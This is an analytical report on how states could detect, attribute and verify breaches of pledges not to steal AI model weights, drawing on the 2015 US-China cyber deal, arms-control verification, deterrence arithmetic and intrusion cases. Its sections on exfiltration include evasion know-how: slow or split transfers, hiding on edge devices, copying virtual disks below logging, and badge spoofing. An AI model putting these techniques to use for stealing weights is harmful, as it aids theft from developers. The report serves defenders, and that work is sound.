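# Detecting and verifying compliance with commitments not to steal AI models

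## Defining what would count as a breach

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal another country's AI models or knowingly help anyone else steal them. No government appears to have made one that names AI models. The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither the American nor the Chinese government would steal commercial secrets by hacking in order to help its companies. An advanced AI model can be a commercial secret, so the agreement arguably already covers some AI thefts.

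To hold a rival to a promise like this, a government has to notice the theft, work out who was behind it, decide whether the act broke the promise, and perhaps convince others. The difficulty depends first on how the promise is worded. The 2015 wording forbids less than it first seems to, and the accuser has to show that each of its conditions was met.

### What there is to steal

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them, using enormous quantities of text, so that the model's predictions improve. Training takes a huge amount of computing, almost none of which is needed to copy the finished file. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice that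 the file was copied.

Besides the weights, a thief might want the methods that produced them, which include code, recipes for the training data, and engineers' know-how, much of it unwritten. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) listed algorithms and this tacit knowledge among the things China may want to steal, along with weights and chips. Competitors may also want a model's outputs, since millions of its answers to users make good training material, though a single answer is of little use to them.

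People outside the developer can have two kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, which is what paying customers get, they can only send queries and read the replies. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can inspect them. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone white-box access. These models are called open-weight.

A thief can take a model in three ways. Hackers can break into the developer's network, find the weights and send them out, which is called exfiltration. An employee with legitimate access can be paid by a foreign party to copy the weights. Someone can also distill the model by asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. This requires only black-box access. The new model has its own weights, and the original file never leaves the developer's servers.

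Lohn reported that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had all accused China of training copies on the outputs of American models. His survey also covers smuggled chips and recruited researchers, but it contains no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Such a theft may still have happened, because one witness's survey could miss it and a company or government that discovered it might well keep quiet. The example below is invented because there seems to be no publicly confirmed case.

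### The 2015 sentence

The core of the promise is one sentence in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit, which says the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The sentence gives trade secrets and other confidential business information as examples and ends with the condition "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) uses the same English words, so the wording itself is not in dispute.

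The two presidents' spoken remarks were less exact than the agreed text. Bejtlich (2015), in *Reviewing President Xi's State Visit*, set them side by side for a House subcommittee twelve days later. He was then chief security strategist at FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions. Obama kept the commercial condition. Xi, in the White House's translation, dropped it and promised that the governments would not engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Taken literally, Xi's promise is broader, since it would also cover theft for military purposes. But an accuser who relied on an interpreter's translation over the agreed text would have a weak case.

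Segal writes in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that by the end of that year Britain had an agreement with China similar to the American one, and G20 members, including Russia and Brazil, had accepted a norm against cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property. He describes early reports on whether the American deal had changed China's behaviour as mixed at best.

To call something a breach of the 2015 sentence, an accuser has to show five things:

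- a taking
- of a protected object
- by a covered method
- with a state doing it or knowingly supporting it
- for a commercial purpose

### One theft, taken through the elements

Suppose a developer in country A keeps the weights of its best model on servers that only forty employees can reach. Someone logs in with one employee's stolen password, splits the file into pieces and sends them over nineteen nights to a rented server in a third country. Ten months later, a company in country B, which has made the 2015 promise word for word, starts selling a model that behaves suspiciously like the developer's.

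To prove the taking, A needs evidence that a copy left without permission, and the best evidence is the developer's own records of those nineteen nights. An intruder who only looked around the network has trespassed but stolen nothing. The product in country B is weaker evidence, because B's company could have distilled the model, or trained on much the same data and ended up with a similar one.

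The protected object is easy to establish here. A has to show that the pieces were the weights and that the developer treated them as secret. Access lists and confidentiality agreements are usually enough to show the secrecy. If the developer had already published the weights, this element would probably fail because they would no longer be confidential.

The method also qualifies, since a remote login with a stolen password is "cyber-enabled" on any reading. The 2015 text does not define that term, but the omission matters more in other cases.

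The developer's logs are not enough to prove state involvement, because they lead only to a rented server. To link that server to a ministry, A needs other evidence, such as payments, intercepted messages, tools and servers that match those used in earlier operations, or perhaps a human source. Under the sentence, A must show either that B's officials or people working under their direction carried out the theft, or that someone else did and B knowingly supported them. The second option may not be easier to prove, because A must show both that B helped and that it did so knowingly.

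Shortly before the summit, Xi told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Chinese government did not steal commercial secrets in any form. Bejtlich wondered whether Xi didn't count the army or the Ministry of State Security as "government", in which case even correctly identifying a military hacker would not disprove the claim. This was one of four possible interpretations he offered, and it is hard to reconcile with international law, under which a state is responsible for its armed forces and ministries, but it shows how much can depend on one undefined word.

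A must also show that B's purpose was to give its companies an advantage. The best evidence would be an order naming a company as the recipient. Without such an order, A can try to show that the model on sale derives from the stolen one, which suggests that somebody passed the file along. Because the condition concerns intent, A does not in principle have to wait for a product. But until there is a product, only secret intelligence is likely to reveal the intent, and if A waits for the product, it learns of the intent ten months late.

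Purpose is also the hardest element to carry over from ordinary trade secrets to AI. In 2015 the United States condemned industrial espionage but accepted and practised political and military espionage. Segal recalls that the administration considered the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management legitimate on those terms. Bejtlich noted that the United States also spies on foreign companies to follow economic conditions and uncover bribery, but has a policy of not giving the results to American firms. A stolen wind turbine design has an obvious commercial use, while a frontier model has a military use as well. Lohn pointed out that leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model off the market, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

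So B can claim that it took the weights to study a potential weapon. If the file never left a military laboratory, B has not breached the 2015 sentence. If the laboratory later gave the file to a company, A could cite the handover as evidence that B had always intended it, and B could reply that it decided to share the file only after taking it.

### Insiders, distillation and companies acting alone

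Small changes to the facts can determine whether the promise covers the case. Suppose an officer of B's intelligence service pays one of the forty employees to carry the weights out on a drive. The file is digital and she uses a computer to copy it, but "cyber-enabled theft" ordinarily suggests hacking, and B would insist on that meaning. Bejtlich foresaw that China might wind down its hacking and recruit more people, or buy more companies, while pursuing the same goals. He thought a shift towards human spies would still benefit American firms, because human thieves are easier to identify and arrest.

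The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, from the same day, goes further. In it, both countries affirm that states "should not conduct or knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property". This wording omits "cyber-enabled", so it covers the employee with the drive. The commercial condition remains, and the commitment is softer because it affirms what states should not do rather than agreeing what the two governments will not do. The fact sheet's next sentence also covers companies, and rules out using "illegal methods" to exploit technology for commercial gain. China's outcome list includes both sentences.

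Distillation doesn't fit either text well. The copier works over a network, but the developer sold it the answers, so it is hard to identify anything confidential that the copier stole. Lohn told the commission that distillation might or might not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American anti-hacking law), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the federal provisions on economic espionage. If American law leaves the point open, the United States would struggle to argue that China promised in 2015 to give up distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that senators introduced in April 2026, might help make the practice explicitly illicit in the United States, but it could not change what another state has promised. Using false names and evading the developer's blocks would strengthen the argument that the access was illicit, but answers sold to customers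 would still not be secrets.

If a company in B hires hackers on its own and no official knows, B has not breached the promise, because the promise binds governments. But the 2015 agreement also commits each country to cooperate, within its national law, with requests to investigate cybercrime and curb malicious activity coming from its territory. A can therefore send B its evidence and ask for help. If B does not cooperate, A has a complaint under that commitment. Once B has the evidence, it also can't claim ignorance. If a ministry later funds the company's work with the stolen model, A has a stronger claim that B knowingly supported the theft, though A would still have to argue that helping a company exploit stolen weights amounts to supporting their theft.

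On a plain reading of the two 2015 texts, the cases come out as follows.

| Case | Sentence on cyber-enabled theft | Broader economic text |
|---|---|---|
| State hackers take weights for a company | Breach | Contrary to the text |
| State hackers take weights for military use only | Outside | Outside |
| State pays an insider to carry weights out for a company | Arguable: depends on "cyber-enabled" | Contrary to the text |
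| State backs a company's distillation campaign | Doubtful: depends on "theft" | Doubtful: depends on "misappropriation" |
| Company steals weights without state knowledge | Outside, but the state should help investigate | State not at fault; the line on companies may apply |

### Promises about AI so far

Washington and Beijing have had chances to write something more specific. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The same article quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in May 2026, on a planned "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The protocol is the closest the two sides have come in public to discussing the security of weights, but it does not address either state's worry about the other's spies.

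In September 2026 the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the key passages from both sides, which commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention theft. Bessent did not mention it either in the parts of his November speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He talked about testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command. The incident channel is also unlikely to cover theft, since human spies quietly copying weights would not resemble the incidents that two analysts described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. One expected notifications when an autonomous AI agent breaks into systems in either country, and the other expected a focus on serious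 physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. Such an oral understanding would be a poor model for a no-theft pledge, since an accuser would have no agreed words to test the conduct against. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for November 27. For now, anyone who accuses a state of breaking its word by stealing a model has to rely on general promises like those of 2015.

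### Four different tasks

An accuser who claims to have "caught" a thief might mean any of four things, which people often confuse. Detection means learning that a copy of the model has left the developer, or that a rival has one. Attribution means establishing which machine, person, organisation or state was behind the theft. Verification means judging from all the evidence, public and secret, whether the other state has kept its promise. Public proof means persuading people who will never see the secret evidence.

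An investigation can succeed at one step and fail at the next. In the invented case, the developer might detect the transfer on the nineteenth night but never trace it past the rented server. Or A's intelligence service might be nearly certain of a breach because it has a source inside B's ministry, but be unable to publish anything without exposing that source. In the real case of the personnel records theft, the gap came at a later step. The US government had detected the theft and had a culprit in mind. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, spoke openly of China in connection with it and said he "kind of salutes them". But the government regarded the operation as ordinary espionage, so attribution did not lead to a charge of commercial theft.

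From the start of the 2015 deal, there was a gap between judging that a side had breached it and proving it. Bejtlich predicted that private security companies would do most of the public verification, repeatedly answering whether the Chinese were still hacking, while the administration stayed fairly quiet. The agreement had no inspectors and no body to rule on complaints. It provided for ministers to meet twice a year to review how promptly each side answered requests for help, and for a hotline to handle problems with those requests.

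## Setting the standard of verification

The 2015 deal had no inspectors, so each government had to decide for itself how well it could check the other's compliance and whether that was good enough. Arms control negotiators have argued about what counts as good enough since the 1970s. Hardly anyone demands certainty. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable". DeSutter (2010), who had run the State Department's verification work for seven years, agrees in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, even though she was attacking that treaty as too weak. The dispute is over which violations a government can tolerate missing, and for how long.

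### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. They could accept missing a few hidden missiles, because a few missiles would not change the balance between two very large arsenals.

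Reagan's officials thought this standard too lax. They believed the Soviet Union would break treaty terms even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would pay a political price if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations that called for a political response. Woolf found that the two standards looked much alike in practice, especially when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

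The best-known definition of effective verification supports her view. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave it while defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Under his definition, which Hafemeister quotes in full in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The definition doesn't cover small violations. Nitze claimed only "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the treaty met his test, in 1988 testimony reproduced by Podvig and Woolf (2019) in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*.

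In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate, but said verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk.

A radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows why governments care about violations that fail Nitze's first test. The Soviet Union built it where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory, so there was no Soviet benefit for the United States to deny. The United States pursued the matter anyway, because a state that ignored one clear rule might be ignoring others. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

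### Satellites, inspectors and the promise not to interfere

Most of the information used to verify these treaties came from "national technical means", the satellites, radars and listening stations that each side operated from outside the other's territory. Both sides would have run them without any treaty. According to a study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the treaties never defined "national technical means", though they defined much less important things in great detail.

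In the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means of monitoring, such as spy satellites, or deliberately conceal forces from them in ways that impeded verification. The 1979 SALT II treaty also barred both sides from encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights if doing so impeded verification. Later treaties included the same promise not to interfere with monitoring.

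On-site inspection came later, with the INF Treaty, which was the first to put American and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Each side could visit declared bases, and the Americans kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they X-rayed missiles leaving the plant. But Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 missile defence treaty, once testified that if he had to choose, he would take technical means over inspections, because inspections could raise ambiguities of their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

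The INF Treaty's inspections, the most intrusive agreed up to then, did not reveal SS-23 missiles held by Soviet allies outside the treaty, which obliged the Soviet Union to eliminate that type. The United States had inspectors at Votkinsk, but it learned of the allies' missiles only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. There turned out to be 72 undeclared SS-23s in programmes with East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect.

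A stolen model is much easier to hide than a missile because its weights fit on a few storage drives, which satellites can't detect. Satellites can find a large data centre and help estimate its power supply, but they can't show which model is running there. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that monitoring without the other state's cooperation is of limited use for checking what its computers do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that states could reliably find even secret data centres, and would rather track the chips. Tracking chips would help a government estimate whether a rival could run a stolen model, but not whether it had one.

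Inspections would also be difficult, because inspectors would need access to every place that might hold a copy of a stolen model, and the inspected state would worry about what else they might see there.

The promise not to interfere with monitoring is the hardest to apply to model theft. The counterparts of spy satellites here are intercepted messages, human sources and access to the rival's own networks, and no state is likely to promise not to interfere with these. A promise not to conceal hacking would also be odd, since spying depends largely on concealment.

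A no-theft pledge is easier to monitor than the missile treaties were in one respect. A forbidden missile sits on the violator's territory, but the theft of a model usually begins on the victim's own network, where the victim can install sensors without anyone's permission.

### Significance, time and benefit

Nitze's three conditions assume that cheating builds up gradually. A state has to build, test and deploy a number of forbidden missiles before they matter, and each step gives the other side a chance to notice. Krass, who studied the technology and politics of verification, observes that a violation meant to gain a military edge must be substantial and stay secret until it is used, which for a missile force can mean hiding it for years.

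The theft of a single copy of a model's weights may do all the damage, because the thief can then make as many copies as it likes. Weight theft therefore has no threshold below which violations are tolerable, as a few missiles might be in arms control.

Not every theft is significant. A thief gains little if it already has a model as good, can download one, or lacks the chips to run the stolen model at scale. A sensible test of significance would be how much sooner the theft gave the thief some important capability than its own work would have done. For the best model of a developer with a clear lead, the difference could be many months.

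Timing is harder still. In the hypothetical theft from country A, no new evidence appeared on A's network after the nineteenth night, and the next sign was a suspicious product ten months later. By then the developer and its competitors would probably have released better models.

The longer country A takes to respond to a theft, the less of the stolen model's advantage it can try to deny country B. As a rough illustration, suppose the advantage falls in a straight line to zero over twelve months. After three months, about 56% of the total advantage is still to come. After ten months, less than 3% is. Real models won't lose their advantage so evenly, and some benefits may last, because B's engineers may have learned from the stolen file how to build their next model. Even so, a response that would be quick by the standards of a missile treaty could come too late to deny B much of the advantage.

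A no-theft pledge may meet the third condition, denying the benefit, least often. The Soviet Union destroyed its declared INF missiles under American supervision, but if B deleted the stolen weights in front of A's inspectors, A still couldn't know whether another copy existed. A could try to reduce the model's value by keeping B's product out of foreign markets or restricting B's access to chips. If B wanted the model to find weaknesses in A's software, A could hurry to fix them. None of these measures would return the two countries to where they were before the theft.

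### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought people paid too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point the next year in the essay "After Detection—What?", writing that a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

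*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the responses to violations that Iklé considered. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people soon forget. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also expected sanctions to be hard to sustain, since the injured state might have other policies it did not want to jeopardise.

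Iklé divided military responses to treaty violations into two kinds. Restorative measures restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty. They are poor deterrents, because a cheat gains if it escapes detection and only breaks even if it is caught. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. But they also harm the injured state, in Iklé's case through higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race, and that state has to convince the cheat in advance that it will take them anyway.

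Critics of arms control thought history had proved him right. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that since 1961 the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, gives the more recent example of the New START treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 while the United States went on observing its limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. In the Krasnoyarsk case, however, the Soviet Union did return to compliance. Podvig and Woolf think the outcome of such disputes often depends on whether both governments still want the treaty.

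The theft of a model usually cannot be undone, so any deterrent has to come from punishment. How severe the punishment must be depends on how often A expects to catch the thief.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Let *G* be what a state gains from stealing a model, and let the payoff from complying be zero. With probability *p*, the victim catches the state and responds, and the state suffers an additional loss *L*.

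Suppose first that detection cancels the gain. The thief then keeps *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so theft is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. This is negative, and the state does better to comply, when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Now suppose that the thief keeps the model whatever happens. It gains *G* for certain and still risks *L*, so theft is worth *G* − *pL*. The state complies when

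*p* > *G*/*L*.

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, the thresholds are 20% and 25%, both surprisingly low. A government that would catch and punish only three thefts in ten could still deter them all if the thief's loss from punishment were four times what the model was worth. The difference between the thresholds is small here, but it grows as the punishment shrinks.

| Loss if caught, with a gain of 1 | Needed *p* if detection cancels the gain | Needed *p* if the thief keeps the model |
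|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Impossible |
| 1 | 50% | Impossible |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% |

If the thief keeps the model and loses no more from the punishment than the model is worth, the thief gains or at least breaks even, however good the detection. Under Iklé's restorative response, detection cancels the gain and *L* is zero, so the thief can expect to gain from theft unless detection is certain.

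The low thresholds are less reassuring than they seem, because *p* is the probability that A detects the theft, attributes it to B, and responds. If A has a 60% chance of detecting the theft, a 70% chance of attributing it once detected, and a 50% chance of acting after that, *p* is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. That is barely enough to deter a thief who would lose the model, and not enough to deter one who would keep it. A's chance of acting is the lowest of the three here, and better sensors wouldn't raise it.

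False accusations raise the thresholds further, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If A would wrongly punish an innocent B 5% of the time, the thresholds in the example rise from 20% to 24% and from 25% to 30%. The danger is real. In 1987 Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, after his agencies had split three to three on whether a violation was probable. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, says the estimates did not account enough for differences in geology between the two countries' test sites. The United States withdrew the charge in 1990.

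Nobody can measure *G* or *L* precisely, and the *p* that matters is the one B's leaders believe. If they think their hackers are too good to be caught, A's true detection rate is irrelevant until A demonstrates it. The formulas still show what A has to improve.

### One theft or a pattern

A government could aim to catch every theft of a leading model in time to respond. This is the right goal by Nitze's test, because a single theft can be significant, but it is probably unachievable against a skilled intelligence service.

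A lower standard would be to detect a programme of thefts. Because models become outdated, a state that wants to keep up by stealing has to steal each new generation, probably from several developers, and each theft is another chance to catch it. If A has only a 10% chance of detecting and attributing any one theft, and the chances are independent, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten thefts. Failed break-ins may not count as breaches of the commitment, but they are also evidence of what B is trying to do.

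The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. A technique that hides one theft may also hide the others. But once investigators recognise a tool or a server from one intrusion, they can search old records for it and may uncover several earlier thefts.

This borrows Baker's idea of a pattern, but for a different purpose. Baker wanted to catch small violations that mattered only in aggregate. Here each theft may matter a great deal, and A settles for the pattern because it can't count on detecting individual thefts.

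If A settles for detecting a pattern of thefts, it would lose some models before it noticed anything, and its punishment would have to be large enough to deter the whole programme. If B plans ten thefts worth 1 each, has a 65% chance of being caught at least once, and would keep everything it took, the punishment would have to be more than 15. A punishment of 4 would be far too small, though it would be enough to deter a single theft that A would catch three times in ten.

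A realistic standard for a no-theft pledge might therefore be that A should have high confidence of detecting a sustained programme of thefts from its leading developers, and of tracing it to the state responsible, before the programme has obtained more than one generation of models. This is much weaker than Nitze's standard, but it would let A decide whether the pledge was worth keeping and whether B deserved whatever A had offered in return.

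### Whether partial monitoring is worth having

Sceptics would say that even this is too hopeful because pledges about hacking can't be verified. Good hackers leave few traces, so A would see a quiet year whether B had stopped stealing or got better at it. After the security company FireEye reported a large fall in Chinese commercial hacking following the 2015 deal, Scott Warren Harold of RAND told The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, that many observers suspected a shift in tactics that was probably temporary.

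This is a strong argument against claiming that B has complied, but a weaker one against having the pledge. FireEye could not see everything, but it saw enough to report a change, and a state that has to change tactics to avoid being seen may steal less or spend more money or effort on each theft. SIPRI also warns against making detection too sensitive, because a system designed to catch every violation produces so many ambiguities and suspicions that it undermines confidence in the treaty.

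How much verification A needs also depends on what A gives up. DeSutter's criteria for effective verification include the other side's record of compliance, the risks if it cheats, the difficulty of denying it the benefit, and the limits that the agreement puts on one's own freedom of action. A no-theft pledge does badly on denying the benefit and, with many rivals, on compliance record and risk, but it does well on freedom of action. Under a missile treaty, an honest state destroys weapons that it may need if the other side cheats. Under a no-theft pledge modelled on the 2015 commitment, A gives up only the theft of models for commercial advantage, which the United States says it doesn't do anyway. If B cheats, A loses models that B would probably have stolen without the pledge. A would give up more if the pledge also covered theft for military purposes, because it might badly want to find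 out what B's most dangerous model could do.

DeSutter's worst case is a weak agreement that people mistake for a strong one, because they then neglect their other protections. For AI models, the most important of these protections is the developer's own security. If a pledge led developers to spend less on guarding their weights, theft would be easier. It would also be harder to detect, because much of the evidence comes from the same security systems.

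## Detecting that model weights have left the developer

Since a stolen model is never missing, its developer has to learn of the theft from records of the copying, or from somebody else.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best regular figures come from Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins for other organisations. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median intruder in its 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in espionage cases. Victims found the first evidence in 52% of all cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%.

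Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, but a spy who has copied a model has no reason to reveal it. If we exclude cases where the attackers announced themselves, an outsider noticed first about 40% of the time.

These figures probably make defenders look better than they are. The median leaves out intruders who were never noticed. The count also stops at the first sign of an intruder, which may come well before the victim learns whether anything was stolen. On the other hand, organisations may call Mandiant in mainly for their harder cases, which would make defenders look worse than they are.

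### The first alert

In 2023 hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. Microsoft, which ran the email service, calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The hackers had somehow obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so they could forge passes. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to study major incidents.

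Microsoft had noticed neither the theft of the key nor its use. The State Department, one of its customers, detected the intrusion through a rule that the department's security team had written. The rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised an alert when an unusual application opened a mailbox. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity that triggered it in June 2023 could have been normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft.

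The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. American investigators later concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating entries in that log, so any victim with the licence would have had the evidence.

A developer can write similar rules for its weights. It might set an alarm for any account that reads the whole weight file when its owner's job only requires running the model, or for a server that suddenly contacts a new address. Google has a rule that alerts the security team if an employee's badge opens a door in one place while the same employee's account connects from another. The main problem with all such rules is false alarms, because a team that gets fifty a day will soon stop looking closely at each one.

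Decoys produce fewer false alarms. A developer can put a file with a tempting name, such as the weights of an unreleased model, where no employee or program has any reason to open it. Anyone who opens it is worth investigating. Microsoft accidentally created something similar when it cancelled the stolen key. Its own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so every further attempt to use it had to come from the hackers, which helped Microsoft work out whom they had targeted. However, backup software may also open decoys, and an insider or a patient intruder who knows where the real weights are can avoid them.

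### Taken, or only within reach

In the earlier hypothetical theft in country A, someone used a stolen password to send the weights to a rented server over nineteen nights. Suppose an alarm flags the transfer on the last night.

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence. They copy the logs somewhere the intruder can't reach, turn off automatic deletion, and save the contents of the server's memory before anyone restarts it. Some intruders clear logs and disguise their changes to files, so Mandiant advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately and to be suspicious of any machine that unexpectedly stops sending them.

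Investigators must also choose between cutting the intruder off and watching longer to learn how the break-in works. British officials faced the same choice with Storm-0558. When the target is model weights, the case for cutting the intruder off is strong, because one more night could be enough to finish copying the file.

They can then try to reconstruct what happened from four kinds of record.

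| Record | What it can show | What the developer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: logins, second factors, permissions | Which account connected, when and from where | Whose access the thief used |
| Storage: each reading or copying of a file | Whether the account opened the weights, and how much it read | Whether the weights were read or only reachable |
| Network: size, time and destination of transfers | How much data left, and where it went first | Whether data left after someone read it |
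| Hardware: drives attached or removed, doors opened | Copying that never touched the network | Whether someone carried a copy out |

The login records in country A identify an employee whose only mistake may have been choosing a weak password. They show that the thief could reach the weights, and many investigations get no further. To show that he read them, the developer needs storage records, which are large because the programs that run the model constantly read the weights. Storage records can also miss the theft. Mandiant describes intruders who copied a server's entire virtual disk from the layer of software underneath it, without logging in to the server.

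Network records show the size of a transfer even when encryption hides its contents. If the nineteen transfers add up to roughly the size of the weight file, the developer has good reason to think they contained the weights. Intruders have ways around this as well. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), says espionage groups now favour routers and similar devices at the edge of a network. These devices usually can't run monitoring software, and they have so little storage that investigators find few traces on them.

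The most convincing evidence of theft is the copy itself, found where it was sent. In the Storm-0558 case, the hackers had rented a server from an American company, so the US government could use legal process to get an image of its disk. The image revealed a compromised State Department account that earlier work had missed. In the invented case, the rented server is in a third country, so A would need that country's help, or A's own spies, to examine it.

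Without these records, the developer can show only that an intruder could reach the weights, not that the intruder took them. Mandiant says companies may in that case have to assume the theft happened and disclose it. That assumption is sensible for a company deciding how to protect itself, but it is little use to a government that wants to accuse another of breaking its commitment.

### Size and speed

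The size of model weights makes them awkward to steal. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

So a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The thief in country A sent about 53 gigabytes over eight hours each night. That takes only about 15 megabits per second, roughly what a household uses to stream a film in high quality, so an alarm set to catch sudden large transfers might well miss it. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, the thief would have needed about 278 eight-hour nights.

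Even a 93-day transfer is shorter than the 122 days for which the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed. To make the transfer take longer than that, the developer would have to hold outbound traffic below about 0.76 megabits per second. Intrusions that Mandiant investigated involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, went unnoticed for 393 days on average, and making the transfer outlast those would require a limit of about 0.24 megabits per second. The comparison is rough and slightly overstates the time available for sending, since an intruder spends some of those days finding the weights.

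A limit this low is more practical than it sounds, because text takes up little space. A server that produced 10,000 words of answers every second would send out about half a megabit per second. But a popular model runs on many servers, each of which may have access to a full copy of the weights. A thief who controlled a hundred of them could take a hundredth of the file from each and, at 1 megabit per second per server, finish in about 22 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the servers' combined traffic, which is much harder when they are also serving millions of customers. Thieves will also look for the fast connections that developers need to move weights between their own data centres.

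He can shrink the file, too. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the transfer time, usually at some cost in quality.

None of these measures would stop an employee from copying the model to a portable drive, and the copying would not appear in network records. A fast drive can write a gigabyte per second, so copying the whole model would take about 17 minutes.

### What an insider leaves behind

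In a well-documented theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, but no weights.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), on and off from May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google's software monitored certain transfers out of its network, but his method helped him evade immediate detection.

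Google caught a later upload in December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted evering, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would put the download after he signed the statement.

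Three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. It then searched his network history and found the uploads, the first of which he had made nineteen months earlier. Google also checked its security footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, which made it look as if he was in his office.

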